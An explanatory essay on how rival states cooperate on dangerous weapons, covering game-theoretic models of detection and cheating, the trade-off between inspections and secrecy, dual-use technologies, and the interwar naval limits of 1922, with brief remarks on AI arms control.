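# How rival states coordinate on dangerous technologies, and whether cooperation needs deliberate maintenance

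## What cooperation between rivals is, and what maintaining it would mean

Rival states sometimes cooperate on the weapons they would use against each other. In 1922 five naval powers, among them Britain, the United States and Japan, agreed to cap their battleships. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1972 the two superpowers limited their defences against missiles. Most states have renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty. Since 2024 American and Chinese officials have talked about the risks of artificial intelligence, and researchers have begun to ask how much of the earlier experience applies to it.

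Some of these arrangements have lasted for half a century, while others collapsed within fifteen years, and scholars disagree about why. Some think that rivals keep to restraint only when both sides gain from it, and that diplomacy will not preserve it otherwise. Others think restraint needs constant maintenance. Sceptics think this maintenance does harm, because inspections expose secrets and treaties make the side that keeps them complacent.

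### Kinds of restraint

The most widely used definition of arms control, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they argued that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, limiting the cost and risk of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Cooperation on these interests does not require friendship, and it does not necessarily involve disarmament. *The Future of Arms Control*, a journal article from the same year, warned that such collaboration might not even reduce the level of armament.

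Read literally, that definition covers almost any military cooperation between enemies, including a telephone line between two capitals. For comparing cases, it is more useful to define arms control more narrowly, as any agreed limit between potential enemies on having, building, testing or using a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* uses a similar definition and gives New START as one example, a treaty that let the United States and Russia build certain nuclear weapons but capped how many each could hold.

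Deconfliction uses rules and communication channels to keep rival forces from clashing by accident, without limiting what they own. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea set rules for how captains should behave near the other side's ships, but it did not limit the size of either navy.

Rivals can also practice tacit restraint, where each side holds back because the other does, without agreeing to anything. Lamberth and Scharre point to the Cold War, when both superpowers showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs (warheads that kill mainly by radiation) without a formal agreement.

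Maintenance is the deliberate work of keeping any of these going: monitoring, holding regular meetings, settling disputes, and revising and renewing terms. Monitoring means gathering information on what the other side is doing, with or without its help. Verification means using that information to judge whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Monitoring can happen without verification. For example, photographing a shipyard by satellite is monitoring even if no treaty exists to check the photograph against.

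### Three situations

No higher authority holds states to their promises. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asks why states cooperate in some cases and not in others. Political scientists have mostly studied this question with small games, in which two states each choose between two policies and numbers rank the outcomes. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

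The prisoner's dilemma is the best known.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by arming whether B restrains itself (5 against 3) or arms (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Mutual arming is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone, but mutual restraint is not, since either side could gain by arming.

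With the other payoffs unchanged, arming against a restrained rival might bring 2 instead of 5, for example because the weapon is expensive and wins little.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted to chase a rabbit for fear that the others will. Both sides now prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and neither gains by abandoning it. But mutual arming is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to arm should arm too. Two states can therefore end up in an arms race even though neither wants to exploit the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should restrain only when p is at least one half.

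In a pure coordination game, the two sides only need to do the same thing. For example, two warships meeting head-on in a strait avoid a collision if both turn to port or both turn to starboard.

| | B turns to starboard | B turns to port |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns to starboard** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A turns to port** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either convention will do, and the danger lies in having none.

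Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argues that a coordination arrangement, once established, is self-enforcing because each side prefers to keep it as long as the other does. A pilot who ignores the common language of air traffic control, for example, endangers his own aircraft. When a state does depart from such a rule, it does so openly to push the others towards a different rule, since it would gain nothing by departing in secret. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state can gain by cheating secretly, so an agreement has to define cheating, and each side must be confident of detecting it at once. Stein's example was the SALT agreements, the American-Soviet limits on strategic weapons in the 1970s, which had elaborate provisions on compliance.

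Stein saw little problem in the stag hunt. If each state knows what the other prefers, both will reach the outcome they like best, and at most they need some assurance. That condition is hard for rivals to meet, because governments change, and a state that is content with the status quo this year may not be in ten years.

Stein also used "self-enforcing" more strictly than many economists do. For the economist Lester Telser, an agreement is self-enforcing if the fear of later retaliation is enough to deter cheating. For Stein, the breach itself must immediately hurt the side that commits it. Most restraint on weapons could be self-enforcing only in Telser's looser sense, because deterrence depends on whether the other side would find out about a breach.

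Real disputes do not each fit a single game. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that nearly every attempt at cooperation contains two problems in sequence. States must first agree on one of many possible deals, which is a coordination problem with conflicting preferences, and then stop each other from cheating on it. Stein himself later moved away from the standard picture of arms races. In *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice* (1990), he called the prospects for arms control bleak because he saw arms races as contests for relative advantage, which negotiation can settle only when one side will accept being somewhat inferior.

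An arrangement that once sustained itself can also stop doing so when states' incentives change. Stein described how countries shared the shortwave radio spectrum by claiming free frequencies and registering them. This worked while there was room, but as the band filled, latecomers came to prefer a jammed signal to none, and some called for managed allocation instead of first come, first served. The coordination problem had become something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

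### How long cheating can go unseen

Cooperation looks hopeless in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but rival states play it for decades, so each can punish the other for defecting. In *The evolution of cooperation* (2006, first published in 1984), Axelrod reported computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated game against one another. The most robust strategy began by cooperating and then copied whatever its opponent did on the previous move. Cooperation could emerge among self-interested players through reciprocity alone, provided the future mattered enough to them.

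We can calculate how much is enough. Let T be the payoff from cheating on a restrained rival, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual arming. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one. Suppose cheating goes unseen for n periods, after which the other side arms and never trusts again.

A state that keeps restraint for ever collects R in every period, a stream worth R/(1 − δ) today. A state that cheats collects T for n periods and P for ever after, which is worth

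[T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ] / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ. Rearranging gives

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, with a "detection lag" in place of n. With the payoffs from the first table (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ = 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30, and cheating is worth the following.

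| Periods before detection (n) | 0.9ⁿ | Value of cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | no |

Restraint survives a detection delay of six periods but not seven. Nothing about the two states' intentions differs between the last two rows.

The longest tolerable delay also depends on the other terms. It drops from six periods to two if a successful cheat would win 9 instead of 5, and to three if the states care less about the future (δ = 0.8). Lopsided deals are fragile for the same reason, as Fearon found. If mutual restraint gives one side 4 and the other 2, the favoured side would stay honest through a delay of thirteen periods but the other through only two, so the agreement can tolerate a delay of only two periods.

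Detection also affects whether restraint begins. Suppose each government must choose between restraint until betrayed and arming from the start. With the same payoffs, this is a stag hunt, in which each government does best by making the same choice as its rival. (The forum essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* makes a general version of this point for situations with some means of enforcement.) If cheating is detected after one period, a government should try restraint even if it sees only a 6 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If detection takes six periods, it needs to be about 79 percent sure. Better monitoring therefore reduces the trust needed for a first step, as well as deterring later cheating.

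The model assumes that punishment is still possible once cheating comes to light. If a state can use the unseen periods to gain a decisive lead (a breakout), later punishment may not work. What matters then is the response window, the time its rival has to respond before the lead becomes decisive. The model also leaves out accidents. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Britain and Germany both began the Second World War refraining from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. It is hard to know how long it would otherwise have lasted in a war of that kind, but both sides had been treating it as conditional, and neither had a way to explain a mistake.

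Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), grouped the conditions for cooperation between states under the stakes, the expected future and the number of players. On the stakes, Jervis (1978) had already argued that cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side gains little and being exploited does little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Under the expected future, Axelrod and Keohane included how reliable and how quick a state's information about its rival is, which is n in the formula above. More players make cooperation harder, because somebody has to identify the cheater, punish it without hurting the innocent, and be willing to bear the burden of doing so. Lamberth and Scharre think Cold War arms control was easier because only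 the two superpowers' agreement was essential.

Axelrod and Keohane thought institutions could change these conditions, for instance by making meetings regular and improving information. This is the main theoretical case for maintenance. Stein was more doubtful that reciprocity alone could sustain cooperation, arguing that states can disappear and so cannot count on an endless game. Stein also argued that the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation will lead states to arm unless they have a formal agreement.

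### What the maintenance claim could mean

People who say restraint between rivals needs deliberate maintenance may mean different things, and evidence for one version of the claim can be useless for another.

They may mean that cooperation does not start by itself. Good evidence for this would be a case where both sides had wanted a limit for years but got one only after someone opened a communication channel or made a proposal. Tacit restraint that developed without any talks would be evidence against it, and Cold War restraint on anti-satellite weapons may be an example. But this claim is only about how cooperation starts, so it could be true even of an arrangement that then lasted fifty years without attention.

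Or they may mean that cooperation decays if left alone. This is plausible, since new technology can let cheating go unseen for longer or make it more rewarding, and the two sides can honestly read an ambiguous clause in incompatible ways. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued something similar. They held that most treaty breaches come from unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation and openness fix them better than punishment does. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) sets out their argument in order to attack it. A case would support the decay claim only if restraint weakened after the upkeep stopped, while both sides' interests stayed roughly the same. An arrangement that lasted through long neglect, despite a real temptation to cheat throughout, would be evidence against it.

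The "roughly the same" condition is hard to meet because governments often stop attending meetings when they have already lost interest in the agreement. In those cases, their absence is a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

The most demanding version of the claim is that even restraint based on fear needs agreed upkeep. Nuclear deterrence is the standard example: each side refrains from attacking because the other could strike back. Proponents argue that deterrence can fail through accident or misreading, or because a new weapon makes striking first look attractive, and that rivals need communication channels and some agreed limits to guard against this. Some writers on AI now make the same argument about a proposed form of deterrence based on threats of sabotage. Near-disasters that a channel or a rule demonstrably stopped would support the claim. Evidence that each side did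 the upkeep alone, by hiding its submarines or hardening its missile silos, would weaken it, because such work shows that deterrence takes effort but not that the effort has to be joint. Long stretches of stable deterrence without agreements would also weaken it.

A case where inspections or meetings started a quarrel that ended restraint both sides had been observing would support the view that maintenance does harm. So would a case where the side that kept a treaty fell behind one that secretly broke it. Some theory also supports this view. Fearon showed that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. Institutions that make the future more certain can therefore make it harder for states to reach an agreement, even though they make the agreement easier to enforce.

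### Why survival proves little

States choose which agreements to make, so the fact that most lasting agreements had commissions and inspections does not show that the commissions and inspections worked. Raustiala (2010) observes in *Information and International Agreements* that states often negotiate "shallow" treaties that mostly formalize the status quo, and that violations are rare as a result.

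Downs and colleagues explained the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that her district's orchestras make no more mistakes than a rival district's, despite far fewer rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not noticed that her orchestras switched to easier music. A treaty's equivalent of difficulty is its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a worked example that started from tariffs of 100 percent, they calculated that the threat of two periods of retaliation could sustain a cut of 5 percent, and that even the threat of permanent retaliation could sustain a cut of no more than about 37 percent. A high rate of compliance with shallow treaties is therefore almost no guide to how much enforcement deeper ones would need.

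The same selection happens before any treaty exists. As Fearon pointed out, states have no reason to negotiate seriously where they expect enforcement to fail, so cases where monitoring was feasible are overrepresented among serious negotiations.

If the parties to a lasting agreement would have behaved the same way without it, its survival doesn't show that inspections worked or that difficult restraint can last without maintenance. The informative cases are those where at least one side had a continuing reason to cheat or leave.

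Four questions help to find them. First, what did each side gain from restraint, compared with what it would probably have done otherwise? This question checks depth, and it has to be answered for each side separately, because a deal that suits one side much better is only as strong as the worse-off side's interest in it. Second, how would a breach have come to light, and how soon? An agreement whose breaches would be discovered within days is very different from one whose breaches could stay hidden for years, even if the texts are similar. Third, who did the maintenance: a standing commission, diplomats at annual meetings, each side's own intelligence services, or nobody? Fourth, how did the arrangement end, or why has it lasted? If it collapsed, the order of events is usually the best clue, especially whether maintenance lapsed before or after the interests changed.

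## Why agreements between rivals are rare

Most arms competition goes on without agreed limits. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her count includes demilitarized zones, measures against accidental war and terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so a count of agreed limits on weapons alone would be smaller.

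The rarity of arms agreements is odd if arming is as wasteful as it looks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or about 2.2 percent of world output. States arm to get better terms in their disputes. If two rivals can foresee the terms an arms race would lead to, they could agree to those terms now and save the money. Political scientists have long made the same argument about war, but arming is far more common than war.

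The usual explanation for why rivals rarely reach agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat and go undetected for too long. Coe and Vaynman object that the time it takes to detect cheating isn't fixed. Unlike a government's resolve, weapons can be observed directly, so a state that wants to prove it has none can let its rival inspect. Fear of cheating therefore explains the rarity of agreements only if something stops states from allowing inspections.

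### A model with inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. The two states are dividing something they both want, worth 1 in each period, and the game can go on forever.

1. A either takes a costly action against B or offers B a share. The costly action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own, and it ends the game.
2. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
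3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest in new arms. An investment may fail, in which case B has to try again later. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new strength to demand more.
4. If the investment fails, A may still discover that B tried. A is more likely to find out if B is open to monitoring than if A has only its own spies and satellites.

Without a deal, B invests in arms, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or arms of its own. Both outcomes are wasteful. In a deal, A offers B a more generous share as long as it sees no sign that B is arming. If A catches B cheating, the two return to the hostile relationship they would have had without the deal.

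B will keep a deal of this kind without any inspections when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | weight on the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |
| λ | chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | chance that A detects an investment that failed | varies |
| S | value that the deal saves, compared with having no deal | 4 |
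| k | cost to B of investing for one period | 0.05 |
| W − V | what B could expect from conflict once newly armed (W), less what it gets if A catches and punishes it (V) | 12 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation, the expected gain from new arms minus the cost of investing in them. The left-hand side is what B risks by investing. S is the most A can offer as a reward for compliance, since A would reject a deal that required it to give up more. B loses the reward if its investment succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the investment fails and A notices, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

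With these numbers, the temptation is 1.09. If A has a 20 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt, B risks only 1.06, so the deal fails. At 30 percent, B risks 1.41 and the deal holds. The break-even point is about 21 percent. Just below that, both states would still be better off with the deal than without it, but B can't credibly promise to keep it.

The faster B can arm, the more closely A has to watch. Doubling λ to 0.2 raises the break-even detection chance from 21 to 48 percent. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect agreements against nuclear proliferation to need closer monitoring in countries that are already good at nuclear technology. A can watch less closely when B would gain less by cheating. Capping one of these countries at a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much less to a state that already has a hundred.

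### How inspections can sink a deal

Suppose A's own intelligence is insufficient, so B would have to admit inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would know of any cheating immediately and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. This holds even if A could respond to a breakout only slowly. It assumes that living under a treaty doesn't weaken A's ability to respond, which people who think treaties make the honest side complacent would dispute.

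An inspection to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show the inspecting state how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring that reassures one state can also improve its prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen its rival's.

A deal with inspections therefore also requires that neither side prefer its best way out. A's is to attack while B is exposed, and B's is to expel the inspectors and arm openly. We can extend the example above with a few more invented numbers. At δ = 0.95, the thing in dispute is worth 20 in total today. Suppose conflict with a closed, unarmed B is worth 12 to A and 4 to B, and conflict once B has new arms is worth 16 to B. Expelling the inspectors and arming then gives B a 10 percent chance of 16 and a 90 percent chance of 4, or about 5.15 after costs. Suppose also that raising detection to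 30 percent requires inspections that shift some of the value of conflict from B to A.

| Value shifted to A | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Sum | Can 20 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5.15 | 17.15 | yes |
| 1 | 13 | 5.15 | 18.15 | yes |
| 2 | 14 | 5.15 | 19.15 | yes |
| 3 | 15 | 5.15 | 20.15 | no |

Detection is good enough in every row to deter B from cheating secretly. The deal in the last row fails because A would gain more by exploiting what its inspectors had learned than by keeping the agreement. B expects this and refuses to let the inspectors in.

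Monitoring thus has a minimum, below which A can't trust B, and a maximum, above which B can't trust A. For some weapons and some pairs of states, the minimum is higher than the maximum, so no inspection scheme will work. The most precise version of the argument that maintenance can do harm is that extra inspections make restraint safer up to the maximum, but beyond it they give the inspecting side a reason to end the restraint.

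In the proofs in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, state B stays closed to monitoring when there is no deal because openness would weaken it in a conflict. It is not trying to conceal its arming, since its rival A already assumes that B is arming. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state is hiding something forbidden.

### Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003

The United States made that inference about Iraq. We now know that Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman ask why the two governments did not strike the obvious bargain, in which Iraq would disarm and prove it, and the United States would lift sanctions and leave it alone.

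American intelligence could not have policed such a bargain from outside. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, then concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Its scientists still knew how to rebuild what they had lost. By 2002 American analysts expected Iraq to hide things well, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them. They concluded that the programmes were continuing, based almost entirely on presumption.

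Inspections could have settled the matter. The Iraq Survey Group settled it after the invasion by searching the country, at modest cost even during an insurgency. But throughout the 1990s the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. The CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places of this kind, according to research by Gregory Koblentz cited by Coe and Vaynman. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

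The choice of sites is weak evidence by itself, because a government with hidden weapons would have kept inspectors out of the same buildings. The recordings and the discovery after the war that there were no weapons are better evidence. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war. That is harder to believe, because it assumes that Washington mainly wanted to stop the weapons programmes. If it also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, a clean inspection report might not have prevented the war. A government that meant to restart its programmes also had another reason to resist permanent monitoring.

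Coe and Vaynman find the same obstacle in the nuclear negotiations of the Cold War and in the talks between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not aircraft. Together with Iraq, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much safer inspections would have saved.

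Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and military secrecy by choosing what inspectors see. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman answer that access to the bases could have given the United States a list of targets, so demanding it might have prevented any deal. A neutral inspectorate that reported only on compliance would avoid this problem in principle, but both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets, which the UN teams in Iraq failed to do.

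### Weapons with civilian relatives

How bad the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Almost every weapon has some civilian counterpart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with a civilian use, even though people often cite such uses as a reason why a weapon can't be controlled. They argue that two features of a dual-use technology matter.

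Whether rivals can reach an agreement depends partly on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Battleships have heavy guns and armour that no freighter needs, whereas the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Military and civilian versions may differ in how they look, how people develop them, where they deploy them, or how long it takes to convert one into the other. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a rival needs closer monitoring to detect cheating.

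The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Nuclear facilities are mostly separate from the rest of a country's military and economy, so inspectors who visit them learn little about its army. Drones are widely used by both the military and civilians, so an inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for armed models may also learn how many military drones the country could build in wartime, along with some valuable trade secrets.

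Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 military technologies on both features. Some technologies changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes in all.

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often do without them. 16 episodes, including warships |
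| **Uses hard to tell apart** | States need inspections and can often tolerate them. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology | States need inspections and can't tolerate them. 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons |

"Dual Use Deception" uses the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used by both militaries and civilians, and whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. The only agreement it finds covering such a technology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The paper expects military AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggests that states try to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities for technologies of this kind.

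Space technology is their most persuasive case, because it moved from one cell to another while the two rivals stayed the same. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs, and American intelligence was good at working out what the Soviet ones were for. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, with no provisions for verification. During the 1970s satellites spread through both the armed forces and the economy, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre close to one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle, and the Americans found no way to prove that it was harmless. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could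 not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information disclosed by inspections could pose an unacceptable risk.

Bad relations are a poor explanation for the failure of the anti-satellite talks. The same governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while those talks were stuck, and the Soviet Union did not invade Afghanistan until that December. The superpowers still showed tacit restraint on anti-satellite weapons without a treaty. The trade-off can prevent an agreement without preventing restraint, so counting treaties understates how much rivals cooperate.

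The nuclear case shows why a niche technology is easier to inspect. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but the secrets they had in mind were about nuclear technology. They also thought that proving to the Soviet Union that they weren't building a bomb would give it less reason to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe had to use judgement to rate each technology high or low on each feature, and they already knew which technologies states had managed to limit. Only two episodes fall in the cell where they expect agreement to be easiest. They also count some failures, including early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, as neutral evidence because states had other reasons not to want limits. The histories of individual negotiations, where officials wrote down what was stopping them, are more convincing than the totals.

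### When agreements happen

Technology helps explain which weapons states limit, but it usually changes too slowly to explain why they agree in one year and not another. In her book, Vaynman attributes the timing of agreements to political volatility, meaning domestic changes large enough that foreign policy might shift with them, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or serious public unrest. She argues that volatility makes agreements more likely even when nobody abroad can tell whether the change is for the better.

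The effect depends on what the other side believed beforehand. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that its rival has little wish to cheat. It can rely on informal restraint without monitoring. If the rival's leader then falls from power and the government's confidence drops to 60 percent, a written agreement with some exchange of information becomes worth having. Vaynman calls this path hedging, and it leads to light monitoring.

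Now suppose the government had been 90 percent sure its rival would cheat, and so would not have signed anything. If a change of leadership lowers that figure to 60 percent, the government still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but the chance of real restraint is now high enough to make an agreement worth trying, provided inspectors can catch a violation early. This is the risking path, and it leads to intensive monitoring.

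Vaynman's main case of risking is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which American officials negotiated while still arguing over what the new Soviet leaders intended. Vaynman also studies two other agreements. The 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan followed a modest thaw and changes of government in both countries. The 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel followed food riots in Egypt and a new government in Israel.

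Vaynman's quantitative chapter tests the argument on pairs of states, using a dataset she built of agreements between adversaries. The chapter compares pairs that had experienced volatility with stable ones. It measures volatility in two ways, by changes of cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots or strikes. One set of tests uses a logit model to estimate how volatility changes the probability that a pair signs an agreement. Another uses a generalized ordered logit, which can handle several ranked outcomes, to estimate how volatility affects the type of agreement.

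In the 2014 dissertation on which the book is based, Vaynman used data from 1816 to 2007 and found that both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts. These results support the claim that unsettled politics can help, but they are weaker evidence of why. Any study of pairs faces the problem that a treaty with a hundred members creates 4,950 pairs of signatories, which don't represent 4,950 separate decisions. A new leader might also bring about an agreement simply by wanting one, without any need for uncertainty abroad. The case studies are needed to separate these explanations because they can trace what each side believed at the time.

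If Vaynman is right, volatility should also matter after an agreement is signed. Two states that chose light monitoring as a hedge may find it inadequate once one of them becomes hostile. They would then need to revise the terms, a form of maintenance, when they are least inclined to help each other.

### Other explanations

Rivals can reach agreements without being on good terms, although many people assume otherwise. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the superpowers signed some treaties during a thaw, such as SALT I in 1972, and others in tense periods, such as the missile treaty of 1987. The United States was still complaining about Soviet violations of earlier agreements when the two sides reached the 1987 treaty. These examples are too few to show that tension makes no difference. Egel and Vaynman also point out that governments can change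 their minds about what they must keep secret. Soviet leaders became less worried about inspections in the mid-1980s, although their weapons were much the same.

Some earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle to agreements, because hawks will attack any treaty as unsafe. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block treaties because the trade-off between transparency and security stops negotiators from getting the inspections that would satisfy them. This explanation fits hawks who fear cheating better than those who want to win the arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that even hawks who want to win should prefer a deal that gives them the same superiority at lower cost, but a rival will concede superiority only if it agrees that it would lose. Their model rules out disagreement on that point, because both sides know everything except whether one of them is secretly arming.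 Real governments often disagree about who would win, and each may then hold out for terms that the other finds absurd.

Governments may also often have no wish to bargain in the first place. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that this was true of the great powers at the time, and that debates about inspection were therefore premature. Leaders did not think that going without an agreement would do them much harm. Their predecessors had been convinced otherwise only by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and every further decade without nuclear war makes the danger easier to ignore. Governments also worry that if they look eager for arms control, the other side will demand concessions on other issues in return. A Russian official who wanted to revive nuclear talks, for example, would have to overcome colleagues who preferred to save the talks as a bargaining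 chip over Ukraine.

Weisiger's explanation is hard to separate from the trade-off because, as Fearon noted, governments rarely negotiate seriously when they expect a deal to fail. If rivals never negotiated, we can't tell which obstacle mattered more. Iraq and the anti-satellite talks are more useful cases because the two sides discussed terms and left records of what each would not let the other see.

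## Naval limits between the world wars, 1922 to 1936

None of the five powers that capped their battleships in 1922 asked to send inspectors into another's dockyards. The limits lasted almost fifteen years, and governments kept renegotiating them until the end.

### The race after 1918

The naval competitors after the First World War had mostly fought on the same side. German crews had scuttled their fleet in 1919. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) gives the number of capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers) in each allied navy, and the number each would have had after building everything already authorized.

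| | January 1919 | 1923–24, with all authorized ships |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 42 | 43 |
| United States | 16 | 35 |
| Japan | 14 | 22 |
| France | 7 | 16 |
| Italy | 5 | 6 |

The American ships would also have been newer and more heavily armed than the British ones, and senior American admirals wanted to double the programme. By July 1919 President Wilson's envoy, Colonel House, was comparing British-American relations with those between Britain and Germany before the war.

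Britain could not afford to win this naval race, but a treaty would at least give it equality with the United States, its creditor and largest trading partner. Congress voted overwhelmingly for naval reductions, which pushed President Harding into calling a conference. Harding also wanted a proposal drastic enough to make Congress pay for more ships if the other powers refused it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told his Secretary of State that he would talk sweetly at first, but "if they don't agree then we'll say 'God damn you ..." Japan's fleet was expensive too. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American account, describes the Japanese as enthusiastic about naval limits but wary of discussing policy in East Asia. France wanted to stay ahead of Italy, and Italy wanted equality with France.

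### The Washington terms

The five powers signed their treaty on 6 February 1922. The text in H.M. Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) sets these ceilings, in tons:

| | Capital ships | Ratio | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
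| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed not to start building new capital ships until November 1931. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, admitted that the ratio was a practical rule rather than an exact calculation of what each navy needed.

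Britain gave up 20 finished ships and four that it was building or planning. The United States gave up 15 finished ships and 13 under construction, and Japan gave up ten finished ships, six under construction and eight planned. Each navy had to make the ships useless for war within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen, though it could convert two into aircraft carriers. The finished American ships were 13 to 20 years old, so giving them up was a small loss. Abandoning the new ones was a real sacrifice, which makes this a deeper agreement than most arms treaties.

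Japan accepted the smaller share on condition that the United States and Britain built no new bases near it. All three froze their fortifications on specified Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii or Singapore. This left the nearest major American base at Pearl Harbor, about 4,000 miles from Japan, and gave Japan the stronger fleet in its own waters despite its smaller share.

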